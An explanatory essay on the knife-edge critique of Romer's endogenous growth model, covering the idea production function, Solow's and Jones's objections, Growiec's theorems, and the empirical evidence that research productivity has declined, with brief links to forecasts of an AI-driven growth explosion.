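# The knife-edge critique of Romer's growth model and what it means for claims of an AI growth explosion

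## How growth models turn research into growth

Endogenous growth theory explains technological progress as a result of activity within the economy. People do research, often in the hope of profit, and their discoveries raise everyone's productivity. Paul Romer set out the theory's best-known model in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), work for which he shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. In this model, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. This result holds only because Romer set one parameter, the exponent on existing knowledge, to exactly one. Economists call this requirement a knife-edge condition, because the economy behaves differently in the long run if the parameter is even slightly higher or lower. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that nothing keeps the parameter at one and that the data contradict that value.

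The same parameter also appears in forecasts about artificial intelligence. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and if they take over the rest of the research too, years of progress might happen in months. Such an explosion may not need the assumption for which economists criticised Romer's model, even though runaway growth seems to require a stronger assumption about research than steady growth does. Several recent models of an explosion start from Jones's equation instead of Romer's, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

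### Output, inputs and what is left over

A growth model is a small set of equations linking what an economy produces to what goes into production. Output, Y, is the value of everything the economy makes in a year, which statisticians measure as GDP. Capital, K, is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment. Labour, L, is the number of workers, or the hours they work. Technology, A, is the stock of knowledge about how to turn capital and labour into something useful. A common way to combine them is

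Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

with α, the weight on capital, at around one third.

Economists can't count technology directly, as they can machines or hours worked, so they infer it from the growth that the other inputs don't explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. With α at one third, the two inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of output growth. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the usual proxy for A. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that TFP estimates depend on how one measures education, the shares of income that go to capital and labour, and sometimes GDP itself.

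Adding machines cannot by itself keep income per person rising. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the standard explanation: if the workforce and technology stay fixed while machines are added, workers eventually have as many machines as they can handle, and one more adds very little. Robert Solow's 1956 model, which dominated the field before Romer, has these diminishing returns to capital. Long-run growth in income per person therefore had to come from technology, A, which rose over time for reasons outside the model.

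### Why an idea is not like a machine

Romer moves beyond Solow's model by first distinguishing ideas from objects. Objects are rival, meaning that one person's use of a barrel of oil or an hour of a surgeon's time prevents anyone else from using it. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same one at once. In *Paul Romer*, Jones (2019) retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with severe diarrhoea. Using the formula does not deplete it, although a clinic can run out of the salts.

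Because a design is nonrival, doubling every input can more than double output. Romer illustrated this with a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double production, the firm needs only a second factory and another 100 workers, because both factories can use the same design. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, it would have doubled every input, and the two factories would produce three times the original storage.

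Let F(A, X) be output from knowledge A and rival inputs X. Copying the factory doubles X and doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), which economists call constant returns to scale. If extra knowledge is useful at all, F(2A, 2X) is greater than 2F(A, X), so ideas and objects taken together have increasing returns.

This is why research can raise income per person, not just total income. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. Output per person therefore depends on the number of computers per person and on the total stock of ideas. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) shows this in a simple economy where labour is the only rival input. Output is A^σ times the number of people making goods, where A is the stock of ideas and σ measures how much ideas matter in production. Output per person is then A^σ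 times the fraction of people making goods, so population size affects it only through its effect on the growth of A.

### The idea production function

The equation for how fast new knowledge appears is the idea production function:

dA/dt = ν · E^λ · A^φ

The left side is the flow of new ideas at a given moment. E is research effort, which economists measure as the number of researchers or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage. The constant ν sets the scale. The two exponents are elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed.

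The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in the same month. At λ = 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work or race for the same patent. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent φ gives the returns to knowledge, and it combines two opposing effects. Old ideas help people find new ones, which raises φ. Jones calls this effect standing on shoulders. But people also tend to find the easy ideas first, which lowers φ. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where every catch may make the next one harder. When φ is positive, the first effect is stronger, and each researcher produces more new ideas than a predecessor did. When φ is zero, the two effects cancel, and when it is negative, each researcher produces fewer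 new ideas than a predecessor did.

A positive φ is not enough for steady growth, which is easy to miss. Growth is a percentage of what already exists. Take φ = 0.5 and let knowledge quadruple: the same researchers now produce twice as many ideas a year, but they add them to a stock four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. Dividing the equation by A makes this visible:

growth rate of A = ν · E^λ · A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

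β is the rate at which proportional improvements get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, says he has alternated between φ and β in his own papers. The two parameters contain the same information, but β is better suited to questions about percentage growth and φ to questions about the number of new ideas.

The returns to research, r, combines both exponents. If technology and research effort each grow at a constant rate, the rise in E^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. The ratio of technology growth to effort growth is then λ/β, which is r. It is also the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a lasting 1% rise in cumulative research effort, so technology rises by 2% if r = 2 and by 0.5% if r = 0.5.

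The table converts between the parameters, with λ = 1. Its last two rows correspond to estimates for American firms and for the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The 0.8 comes from their estimate for Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

| φ | β | r | New ideas per researcher after A doubles | Growth rate with the same researchers after A doubles | Where the value arises |
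|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no finite value | 2 times as many | unchanged | Romer's model |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.74 times as many | 87% of its former level | Moore's law |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | unchanged | 50% | firm-level data, roughly |
| −2.1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.23 times as many | 12% | US economy as a whole |

The figure for the whole economy is the least settled of these. It is 3.1 in the article published in 2020 and 3.4 in an earlier draft, and Jones rounds it to 3.

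### Slowing, exponential and hyperbolic growth

How an exponent decides the long-run course of growth is easiest to see in an equation with nothing else in it:

dx/dt = x^p

The growth rate of x is x^(p−1). If p is below one, the growth rate falls as x grows. If p equals one, the rate is constant and x grows exponentially. If p is above one, the rate rises as x grows. Starting from x = 1, successive doublings take the following amounts of time, in arbitrary units.

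| p | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | x reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 2.34 | never |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | never |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | at time 1 |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times add up as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. The solution is the hyperbola x = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at time 1. A date at which this happens is called a finite-time singularity. Any constant exponent p above one produces a singularity, at time 1/(p − 1) when x starts at one. The singularity comes later as p gets closer to one, at time 10 for p = 1.1 and time 100 for p = 1.01.

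Cunningham and colleagues call the case where p is below one "fizzling out". The phrase is a little strong, since when p is 0.5, x still grows quadratically without limit and only its percentage growth rate declines. They also caution that real elasticities may not stay constant, so an economy or a technology can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. Ord's general test is that if dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to rise from its starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range, so there is a singularity only if the integral is finite. For f(A) = A·log(A), the integral is infinite. Technology that starts at 10 and follows this equation passes 500 after one unit of time and 24 million after two. It eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is finite at every date. Power laws, the form economists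 habitually use, cannot produce this intermediate kind of growth.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally. He treats the singularity as a date before which something missing from the equation must take over. Exponential models also break down eventually. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until they crowd each other, but the exponential still describes the early hours well. A hyperbola could likewise fit a period in which technology improves by many orders of magnitude, and then stop fitting. "Explosive growth" below means hyperbolic growth unless the text gives another meaning. Davidson, for example, uses the phrase for growth in world output above 30% a year, which doesn't require a singularity.

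With research effort constant, the idea production function is this same equation apart from a constant, and p is φ. If better technology increases research effort, knowledge feeds back into its own growth by a second route, and the effective exponent p is larger than φ. This happens when whatever does the research, whether people or AI systems, is what Davidson calls accumulable, meaning that its stock rises because output rises. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can invest in more of them. People were also accumulable for most of history, when more food meant more surviving children, but this ended in the late nineteenth century as richer families began to have fewer children.

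### Romer's model of 1990

Romer wanted to explain technological progress, which Solow had left outside the model. He assumed that better instructions for combining raw materials are central to growth, that people develop them largely in response to market incentives, and that once someone has paid to develop a set of instructions, anyone can reuse it at no further cost. Together, these premises rule out a textbook competitive market. In such a market, paying each worker and machine the value of what it adds to output uses up a firm's revenue, so nothing is left to pay for the instructions.

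Romer solved this with patents. In his model, researchers produce designs for new kinds of machine, and a firm that buys a design holds a permanent patent on it and rents out the machines above cost. The profit pays for the research. A patent does not, however, stop other inventors from reading it and learning from it, so every design also adds to a stock of knowledge that all researchers share. The stock of designs grows according to

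dA/dt = δ · H_A · A

where H_A is human capital in research, that is, researchers weighted by their education and training, and δ is a constant. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1. An engineer today and one with the same schooling a century ago have equal human capital, in Romer's illustration, but today's engineer gets more done by drawing on a hundred years of solved design problems. With φ at one, the engineer's output of designs rises in exact proportion to that inheritance.

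Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ · H_A. If the research workforce produces 2% growth, doubling it produces 4% growth permanently. Romer held population and total human capital fixed, so growth in the model doesn't require a growing workforce. It depends on how many skilled people work in research, so a research subsidy or tax that changes this number permanently changes the growth rate. Opening to trade can also raise growth by enlarging the market for new designs. Economists call this fully endogenous growth because it continues with a constant population and policy can change its long-run rate.

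Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model", because he had made the flow of designs proportional to A. If a researcher's productivity rose less than in proportion to A, skilled people would gradually move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He chose proportionality partly because it made the algebra tractable and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He considered whether they were, or one day would be, an empirical question that this kind of theory could not settle.

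## Why Romer's equation needs an exact value

Economists often pick an exponent because it keeps the algebra simple, and usually little depends on the choice. Romer's φ is an exception. With a constant number of researchers, the idea production function reduces to

dA/dt = c · A^φ

where the constant c depends on how many researchers there are. Growth fades if φ is below one, holds steady at one and explodes above it. How soon this happens follows from a simple rule: if g is the growth rate of technology, 1/g rises by 1 − φ every year, which is a fall when φ is above one. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g hits zero.

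Suppose technology grows at 2% a year at the start, so that 1/g starts at 50. After t years the growth rate is

g(t) = 0.02 / (1 + (1 − φ) · 0.02 · t)

At φ = 0.95, 1/g rises by 0.05 a year, so it takes a century to go from 50 to 55, as growth falls from 2% to 1.8%. At φ = 1.05, 1/g falls by 0.05 a year and takes 1,000 years to go from 50 to zero. Both changes happen faster when φ is further from one.

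| φ | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Growth after 500 years | Technology after 100 years (start = 1) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 4.0 | growth fades to zero |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 6.7 | growth fades to zero |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.4 | growth stays at 2% |
| 1.05 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 8.2 | infinite after 1,000 years |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | infinite | – | infinite | infinite after 100 years |

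These dates depend on g, the initial growth rate of technology. The singularity comes after 1/((φ − 1) · g) years, so at φ = 1.05 a technology that began by improving at 100% a year would reach it after only 20 years.

### What changes abruptly at one, and what does not

People who call φ = 1 a knife edge may mean, correctly, that the economy's long-run growth rate changes abruptly there. Given unlimited time, growth falls toward zero if φ is 0.95, 0.99 or even 0.9999, and it stays at 2% only if φ is exactly 1.

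They may also mean that observable growth changes abruptly at φ = 1, which is false. At any date before a singularity, the growth rate varies smoothly with φ, and for values between 0.95 and 1.05 it is still between 1.8% and 2.2% after a century. Actual growth varies by about as much. Jones reports in *Growth and Ideas* that American income per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994, a record he regards as remarkably stable. An economist could not tell from those figures whether φ was 0.95 or 1.

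Jones concedes that the evidence does not necessarily exclude φ = 0.95 and that, by continuity, the economics of 0.95 and of one "cannot be that different". He sees the main difference in the effects of policy. If a government permanently doubles the number of researchers, the growth rate doubles permanently when φ = 1, but the increase in growth fades when φ is below one.

At 0.95, however, the boost to growth wears off very slowly. In the equation above, doubling the researchers (with λ = 1) raises growth from 2% to 4%. A century later, growth is still 3.3%, against 1.8% without the extra researchers. The two growth rates eventually converge, so economists would say that doubling the researchers affects only the level of technology, not its long-run growth rate. But that level ends up 2^20 times higher, or about a million times. In practice, the difference between this and a permanent rise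 in growth would not have mattered to any government so far.

### From capital to knowledge

The best-known statement of the objection predates Jones's papers and concerns capital. In the first endogenous growth models of the 1980s, economists got permanent growth by dropping the diminishing returns that had eventually stopped it in Solow's model. They defined capital broadly, to include skills and sometimes knowledge, and assumed that doubling it doubled output. Robert Lucas, who built one of these models, noticed that even slightly diminishing returns would stop growth. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, added that slightly increasing returns would be just as damaging to these models.

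Solow considered an economy whose output is K^1.05, where K is capital. With 20% more capital, it produces a little over 21% more output. He thought economists might be unable to detect such a small departure from strict proportionality. If the economy invests a tenth of its output and starts with capital worth about one year's output, it reaches infinite output in about 200 years. He applied this to "a country like Germany or France".

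The date comes five times sooner than in the table because Solow's assumptions make capital grow by 10% a year at the start, far faster than in either country. With 2% growth at the start, the same exponent gives 1,000 years. Solow didn't take the date literally. He anticipated the reply that it might be a million years away, and answered that the exponent would then have to be so close to one that nobody could tell the difference (1.00005, with 2% growth at the start). The model therefore needs exactly constant returns, and Solow compared counting on them to believing in the tooth fairy.

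This last step is weaker than it looks. If nobody can distinguish an exponent of 1.00005 from 1, then a model that uses exactly 1 describes the economy well for as long as anyone will care about it. The argument is stronger against someone who must explain why the exponent should be even within 0.05 of 1.

Solow was kinder to Romer's 1990 model because he thought the real value of the new theory would come from attempts like Romer's to explain innovation. But he complained that theorists tended to assume the result they wanted. If each innovation raises productivity by a given percentage (φ = 1 in the notation used here), more research permanently raises the growth rate. If each innovation adds only a fixed amount (φ = 0), more research raises productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Solow did not know which assumption was better, but he did not think that simply adopting the stronger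 one proved anything.

Jones argued against φ = 1 in two 1995 papers. Groth (2004), in *Innovation and Growth*, summarises his argument: the exponent could easily be negative if people find the easiest ideas first, and even if old ideas help researchers find new ones, neither theory nor evidence gives a reason to expect exactly one. Groth also repeats Solow's 200-year calculation with knowledge in place of capital, and the arithmetic is identical. Jones made the argument again in *Growth* (1999) and in *Growth and Ideas*, a 2005 handbook chapter. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, reject his conclusion and defend the idea that growth can continue with a constant population, but they also present his argument as an extension of Solow's from capital to innovation.

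### Why copying a factory does not settle the matter

Economists have a good argument for an exponent of exactly one in the production of goods. A firm can double its output by copying its factory, so returns to rival inputs are constant, and few economists find this exact value suspicious. One could naturally try the same argument on research.

The argument from copying a laboratory is about λ, the exponent on research effort. Copying a laboratory would mean hiring a second team, buying the same equipment and giving both teams the same library. If the teams work on different problems, together they find twice as many ideas as one team would. The argument is weak even for λ, because a perfect copy of the first team would make the same discoveries.

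The exponent φ describes how a research team's rate of discovery changes when its knowledge doubles and the team stays the same. Copying existing knowledge doesn't double it. Jones distinguishes the design of a computer chip, which is an idea, from copies of its blueprint, which are objects like the factory's other supplies, so a second copy adds nothing to what the engineers know. Doubling knowledge takes different ideas, and how much they help with the next discovery depends on what they are. Groth accepts that the replication argument fails here, as do Dalgaard and Kreiner.

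Where the argument does hold, it doesn't determine φ. If λ is one, doubling both the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas yields four times as many new ideas at φ = 1, 2.8 times as many at φ = 0.5 and twice as many at φ = 0. All three values are compatible with perfect copying of laboratories. If anything, the simplest assumption is that a researcher finds the same number of ideas a year however many already exist, which would make φ zero. Jones concludes that little intuition or evidence supports φ = 1.

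### The linear equation in every growth model

A defender of Romer can answer that other growth models are no better. Steady exponential growth means that something, X, increases by a constant percentage, and this is the same as writing

dX/dt = constant · X

An equation of this kind is linear, because X appears on the right with an exponent of one. Any model that generates steady growth must contain a linear equation, though finding it may take some rearranging when several quantities grow together. Romer pointed this out in 1995, and Jones made it the basis of what economists call the linearity critique. In *Population and Ideas*, Jones describes the whole literature on endogenous growth as a search for the right linear equation, and asks for an intuitive and compelling reason why the chosen equation should be linear.

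In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones cites Joseph Stiglitz and Edmund Cannon for the view that discomfort with requiring an exact value helps explain why endogenous growth models did not catch on in the 1960s, even though economists had already written several.

In the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*, Jones (2023) lists growth models by what they use as X. The last column below shows what each choice requires.

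| Model | What grows | Linear equation | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solow | technology, A | dA/dt = g · A | technology improves by a fixed percentage a year, for reasons outside the model |
| AK | capital, K | dK/dt = s · A · K, with A constant | twice the capital produces twice the output |
| Lucas | skill per person, h | dh/dt = u · h | an hour of study adds twice as much skill to a person who is twice as skilled |
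| Romer, also Aghion and Howitt | ideas, A | dA/dt = R · A | twice the knowledge makes a researcher twice as productive |
| Semi-endogenous | population, L | dL/dt = n · L | twice as many people have twice as many children |

Here s is the share of output that people invest, u is the time they spend studying, R is research effort, and n is the population growth rate.

Jones tests such an equation by holding people's decisions fixed, doubling X, and asking whether the yearly increase in X would also double. In the AK model, this means asking whether doubling capital would double output. Capital's share of income suggests an exponent on capital of about one third, so doubling capital would raise output by roughly 26%. Counting skills as capital raises the exponent somewhat. For the exponent to reach one, each firm's investment must also make other firms more productive, by exactly enough to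 make up the difference.

For Lucas's model, Jones imagines someone who studies ten hours a week and lives forever. The natural guess is that ten hours add about as much skill late in this person's education as early on. Lucas preferred the linear form, in which people learn in proportion to what they already know, and said openly that he chose it because it produces sustained growth. Each additional year of schooling raises wages by a roughly constant percentage, which seems to support him, but Jones notes that Mark Bils and Peter Klenow can account for the same pattern with an equation in which the exponent on existing skill need not be one.

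Solow's model has the same problem. Capital alone cannot sustain growth in it, so Solow had to add a linear equation for technology. Jones calls that linearity "completely unmotivated". Solow's 1994 essay partly defends the approach by arguing that technological progress from outside the model need not have a constant rate, and can speed up or slow down for reasons that make sense afterwards. This is fair, but it means that the model describes steady growth when it happens without explaining it.

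The models of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and of Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, also lead to Romer's equation, though the linearity is harder to spot. In these models, new products replace old ones of lower quality. Each researcher produces a constant number of ideas, which looks like φ = 0, but each idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so later ideas add more to it than earlier ones. Jones prefers to place the linear equation in population growth, since people reproduce in proportion to their number.

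### What the theorems prove

If every model of steady growth contains an exact condition, finding one in Romer's cannot be a decisive objection. Christiaans (2004), in *Types of balanced growth*, proves that the existence of a steady state, a path of constant growth rates, generally depends on knife-edge conditions. He also shows that if an economist accepts a linear equation for population, the only models that need no further exact condition are semi-endogenous models in which a larger population does not raise the growth rate. Given that equation, Jones's model needs one fewer knife-edge condition than Romer's.

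Growiec goes further in *Beyond the Linearity Critique*. He argues that because balanced growth always requires such a condition, a linear equation is not a valid reason to reject a growth model.

Some economists hoped to avoid the need for an exact condition by no longer requiring growth to be exponential. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, argue that growth theory needs a broader idea of what counts as regular growth. The path for φ = 0.95 in the table at the start of this section is an example, because growth slows down but still follows a simple formula.

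In *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, Growiec (2010) proves that every model that reproduces a smooth growth pattern chosen in advance must satisfy at least one knife-edge condition. He calls a condition knife-edge if an arbitrarily small change to any value that satisfies it can break it. The pattern can be exponential growth, growth that slows in a regular way, the S-shaped curve of an animal population on an island, or growth that is faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. The proof takes a model that yields the chosen path exactly and adds a tiny constant to one of its equations. The old path no longer solves the new equations, however small the constant is. Growiec observes that choosing a more general pattern only moves the exact condition one level deeper.

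Growiec also shows that the abrupt change at φ = 1 is not special. In any model where a quantity grows without limit, adding a suitable term, however small, can make the quantity reach infinity at a finite date or stay below a ceiling. For example, suppose that φ = 0.5, knowledge initially grows 2% a year, and people forget 0.01% of all knowledge each year. Knowledge would otherwise grow forever, though at a falling rate, but forgetting keeps it from ever exceeding 40,000 times its starting level. By this standard, a model with φ = 0.5 is as fragile as Romer's.

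In the same example, knowledge takes tens of thousands of years to get near that ceiling, and the forgetting is almost invisible for the first few centuries, so the theorem implies little about any period that matters to people. Growiec proves that a nearby model with a different long-run outcome exists, but his theorems do not establish how soon the two models diverge or which exact conditions are likely to hold in the real world. He says explicitly that economists may still look for the most plausible condition. He also points out that no statistical test on real data could reject a sufficiently small deviation from φ = 1, so evidence cannot confirm or refute the exactness itself.

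### When an exact value counts against a model

A model can reasonably assume an exact value if there is a good reason for it. For constant returns to rival inputs, the reason is that copying a factory and everything in it doubles output. A process that pushes the economy towards the required value is also a good reason, and Solow's 1956 model became famous for providing one.

Before it, economists used a model by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which steady growth required that

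s · a = m + n

with s the share of output that people save, a the output from each unit of capital, m the growth of output per worker and n the growth of the labour force. Nothing linked the four numbers, so only luck could make the two sides equal, and without it unemployment would rise for decades or the economy would run out of workers. Solow let a adjust. When workers become scarce, wages rise relative to the cost of machines and firms use more machines per worker. Each machine then adds less output, so a falls until the equation holds. The exact condition remained, but it no longer took luck to meet it.

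Romer's φ has no such support. It describes how discoveries build on one another, and if it were 0.8, no price or wage would move it towards 1. Jones, using a term from Solow's 1956 paper, calls linearity a "crucial" assumption, meaning that the conclusions depend sensitively on it and so it should be realistic. By that test the objection to Romer is fair, at least for his conclusions about the permanent effects of policy. It is much weaker against using his equation to describe growth over a few decades.

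The closer φ is to one, the longer the approximation lasts. Groth gives an example from a related model, in which firms learn by investing and the convenient value of the learning exponent is again one. If the true value is 0.8 and the government raises its subsidy for capital from 0.40 to 0.56, then after 60 or 70 years a model that assumes one can predict twice the capital intensity that a model with the true value would. An economist who relied on the first model could badly misjudge whether the subsidy was worthwhile.

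Romer's equation doesn't need an exact value of φ if growth only has to be roughly constant, which is closer to what economists observe. If growth starts at 2% and must stay between 1.8% and 2.2% for a century, with a constant number of researchers, any φ from about 0.945 to 1.045 works. This is no longer a knife edge in Growiec's sense, because most values in the range have neighbours that also work. But the range is only about 0.1 wide, and it shrinks to about 0.01 if growth must stay within the same limits for 1,000 years. Someone who believes in Romer's model still has to explain why φ should fall inside this range, when fishing-out alone could make φ negative.

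Jones's concession about φ = 0.95 also means that he needs evidence that φ is well below one. If 0.95 and one are nearly the same in practice, showing only that φ is not exactly one achieves very little.

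## The evidence that more researchers did not bring faster growth

If φ is one, the growth rate of technology is ν · E^λ, so it must rise whenever the number of researchers rises. Economists can check this without estimating φ by comparing the number of researchers with the growth rate over several decades. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, did this for four rich countries and found that the number of researchers had risen substantially but growth had not sped up.

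### Jones's tests of 1995

Jones started from the stability of American growth. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 would have overestimated income in 1987 by only about 5%. Yet after the Second World War rich countries opened to trade, lengthened schooling and invested more in equipment, and each of these changes should have permanently raised growth according to at least one endogenous growth model. Jones used this stability to test such models. If lasting changes in a variable permanently change growth in a model, then for the model to be right, either that variable must have no lasting trend or something else must have cancelled its effect.

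Jones first applied the test to AK models, in which growth rises with the share of income that people invest. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, spending on equipment rose from 4.4% to 7.2% of GDP in the United States and from 3.4% to 9.8% in Japan. Growth did not rise in either country. He estimated that a permanent increase in investment raises growth for eight to ten years at most.

Romer's model failed by a wider margin. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it grew from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, and it also rose strongly in France and Germany. Over roughly the same years, TFP growth drifted down in France and Japan and had no clear trend in Germany or the United States. Jones regressed TFP growth on the number of researchers and found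 a long-run effect of zero or below.

Growth varies so much from year to year that these tests are not very precise. Jones's 95% confidence interval for the change in average American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. But even the largest rise in that range would only have doubled growth, while the number of American researchers rose fivefold after 1950 alone.

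Jones's companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), changes Romer's model to fit this evidence by assuming that φ is less than one. Long-run growth then depends on population growth.

### What an eightfold rise should have done

Ideas cross borders, so American growth may depend on research elsewhere. Jones therefore added up the researchers in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002). Their number grew by 4.8% a year from 1950 to 1993, an eightfold rise. American income per person kept growing at close to 1.8% a year, its average over the previous 125 years.

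With φ and λ both at one, an eightfold rise in researchers multiplies the growth rate by eight. Growth that began at 2% would have reached 16%, fast enough to double income in under five years. Duplicated work lowers λ, but even at λ = 0.5, growth is multiplied by the square root of eight and reaches 5.7%. To keep growth below 2.2%, λ would have to be under 0.05, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers produced only about 3% more ideas.

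The prediction still fails if research takes a long time to affect productivity. American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s, according to Bloom and colleagues. With a 20-year delay, the research effort behind growth in the 2000s would still have been several times the effort behind growth in the 1950s.

### Measuring research productivity

Critics of the 1995 papers responded to these totals by arguing that a larger economy makes more products, so the number of researchers working on each product may not have risen, and each group might be as productive as ever. Jones says he wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* with Bloom and others because of this objection. They looked at single products and firms as well as the whole economy.

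Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. When λ = 1, research productivity equals ν · A^(−β). Romer's model sets β to zero, so it predicts that research productivity stays constant as long as ν does.

Most data are on research spending, not numbers of researchers. Bloom and colleagues convert spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the average income of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, although laboratories also spend it on equipment. Dividing by consumer prices would have biased the test, because research spending rises with income even in a model where a constant number of researchers keeps growth steady. Using wages also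 partly adjusts for talent, since less able researchers presumably earn less and so add less to the total.

For the whole American economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares TFP growth with investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two. At this pace, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

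### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

Computer chips are the clearest case, because they followed Moore's law for decades. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment. The effort behind each doubling of the transistor count was 18 times larger in 2014 than in 1971. That factor ranges from 8 to 26 across their industry-wide measures, depending on which spending they count. For Intel alone it is 347, and the blog Nintil asks whether Intel is driving the result. If so, some companies may have become worse at research while ideas stayed equally easy to find. But the industry-wide measures are more informative, because Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 and the 347 mostly reflects the company's growth.

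For crops, the measure of technology is yield per acre. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady rate. Research on better corn seed increased 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, while the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, productivity fell 12-fold for corn and rose for cotton, the only increase among the eight crop estimates.

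In medicine, research effort at American drug companies rose ninefold between 1970 and 2007, while the number of new drugs approved each year barely changed. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of eleven by 2007, but approvals then picked up, and by 2014 it was down by a factor of five from 1970. Bloom and colleagues also divided the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease by the number of published clinical trials on each disease. By this measure, productivity fell about fivefold for cancer and 25-fold for heart disease. These estimates are weaker than those for chips, because researchers may publish more papers without doing more research. Productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas in a field can become easier to find for a while.

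The firm-level data cover publicly traded American companies, with sales growth as the main measure of new ideas. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the firms and stayed roughly constant at fewer than 5%. Sales growth is a poor measure of ideas, since it may slow for many other reasons as a company matures, but using stock-market value or employment instead still gives large declines in research productivity.

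The table shows the 2017 estimates, all with λ = 1. The estimates for soybeans and wheat lie between those for corn and cotton.

| Case | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research only | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 7.2 | −6.2 |
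| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 11-fold | fell 3.8-fold | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Listed firms, sales over three decades | 3.8-fold | fell 9.2-fold | 1.1 | −0.1 |

### Why β is so low for chips

Chips have a lower β than the whole economy, even though their research productivity fell faster, by 6.8% a year against about 5%. This is because β is measured per unit of progress, and chips progressed far more. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold while research productivity fell 18-fold. In the whole economy, TFP about tripled while research productivity fell 41-fold. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in technology gives 6.8/35, or about 0.2, for chips and 5.1/1.5, or 3.4, for the economy (3.1 in the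 published article).

Even a β of 0.2 matters over a few decades. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the equation implies that transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold. Progress in chips was steady because the industry kept adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it did so because chips are useful almost everywhere, which made the extra research worth paying for.

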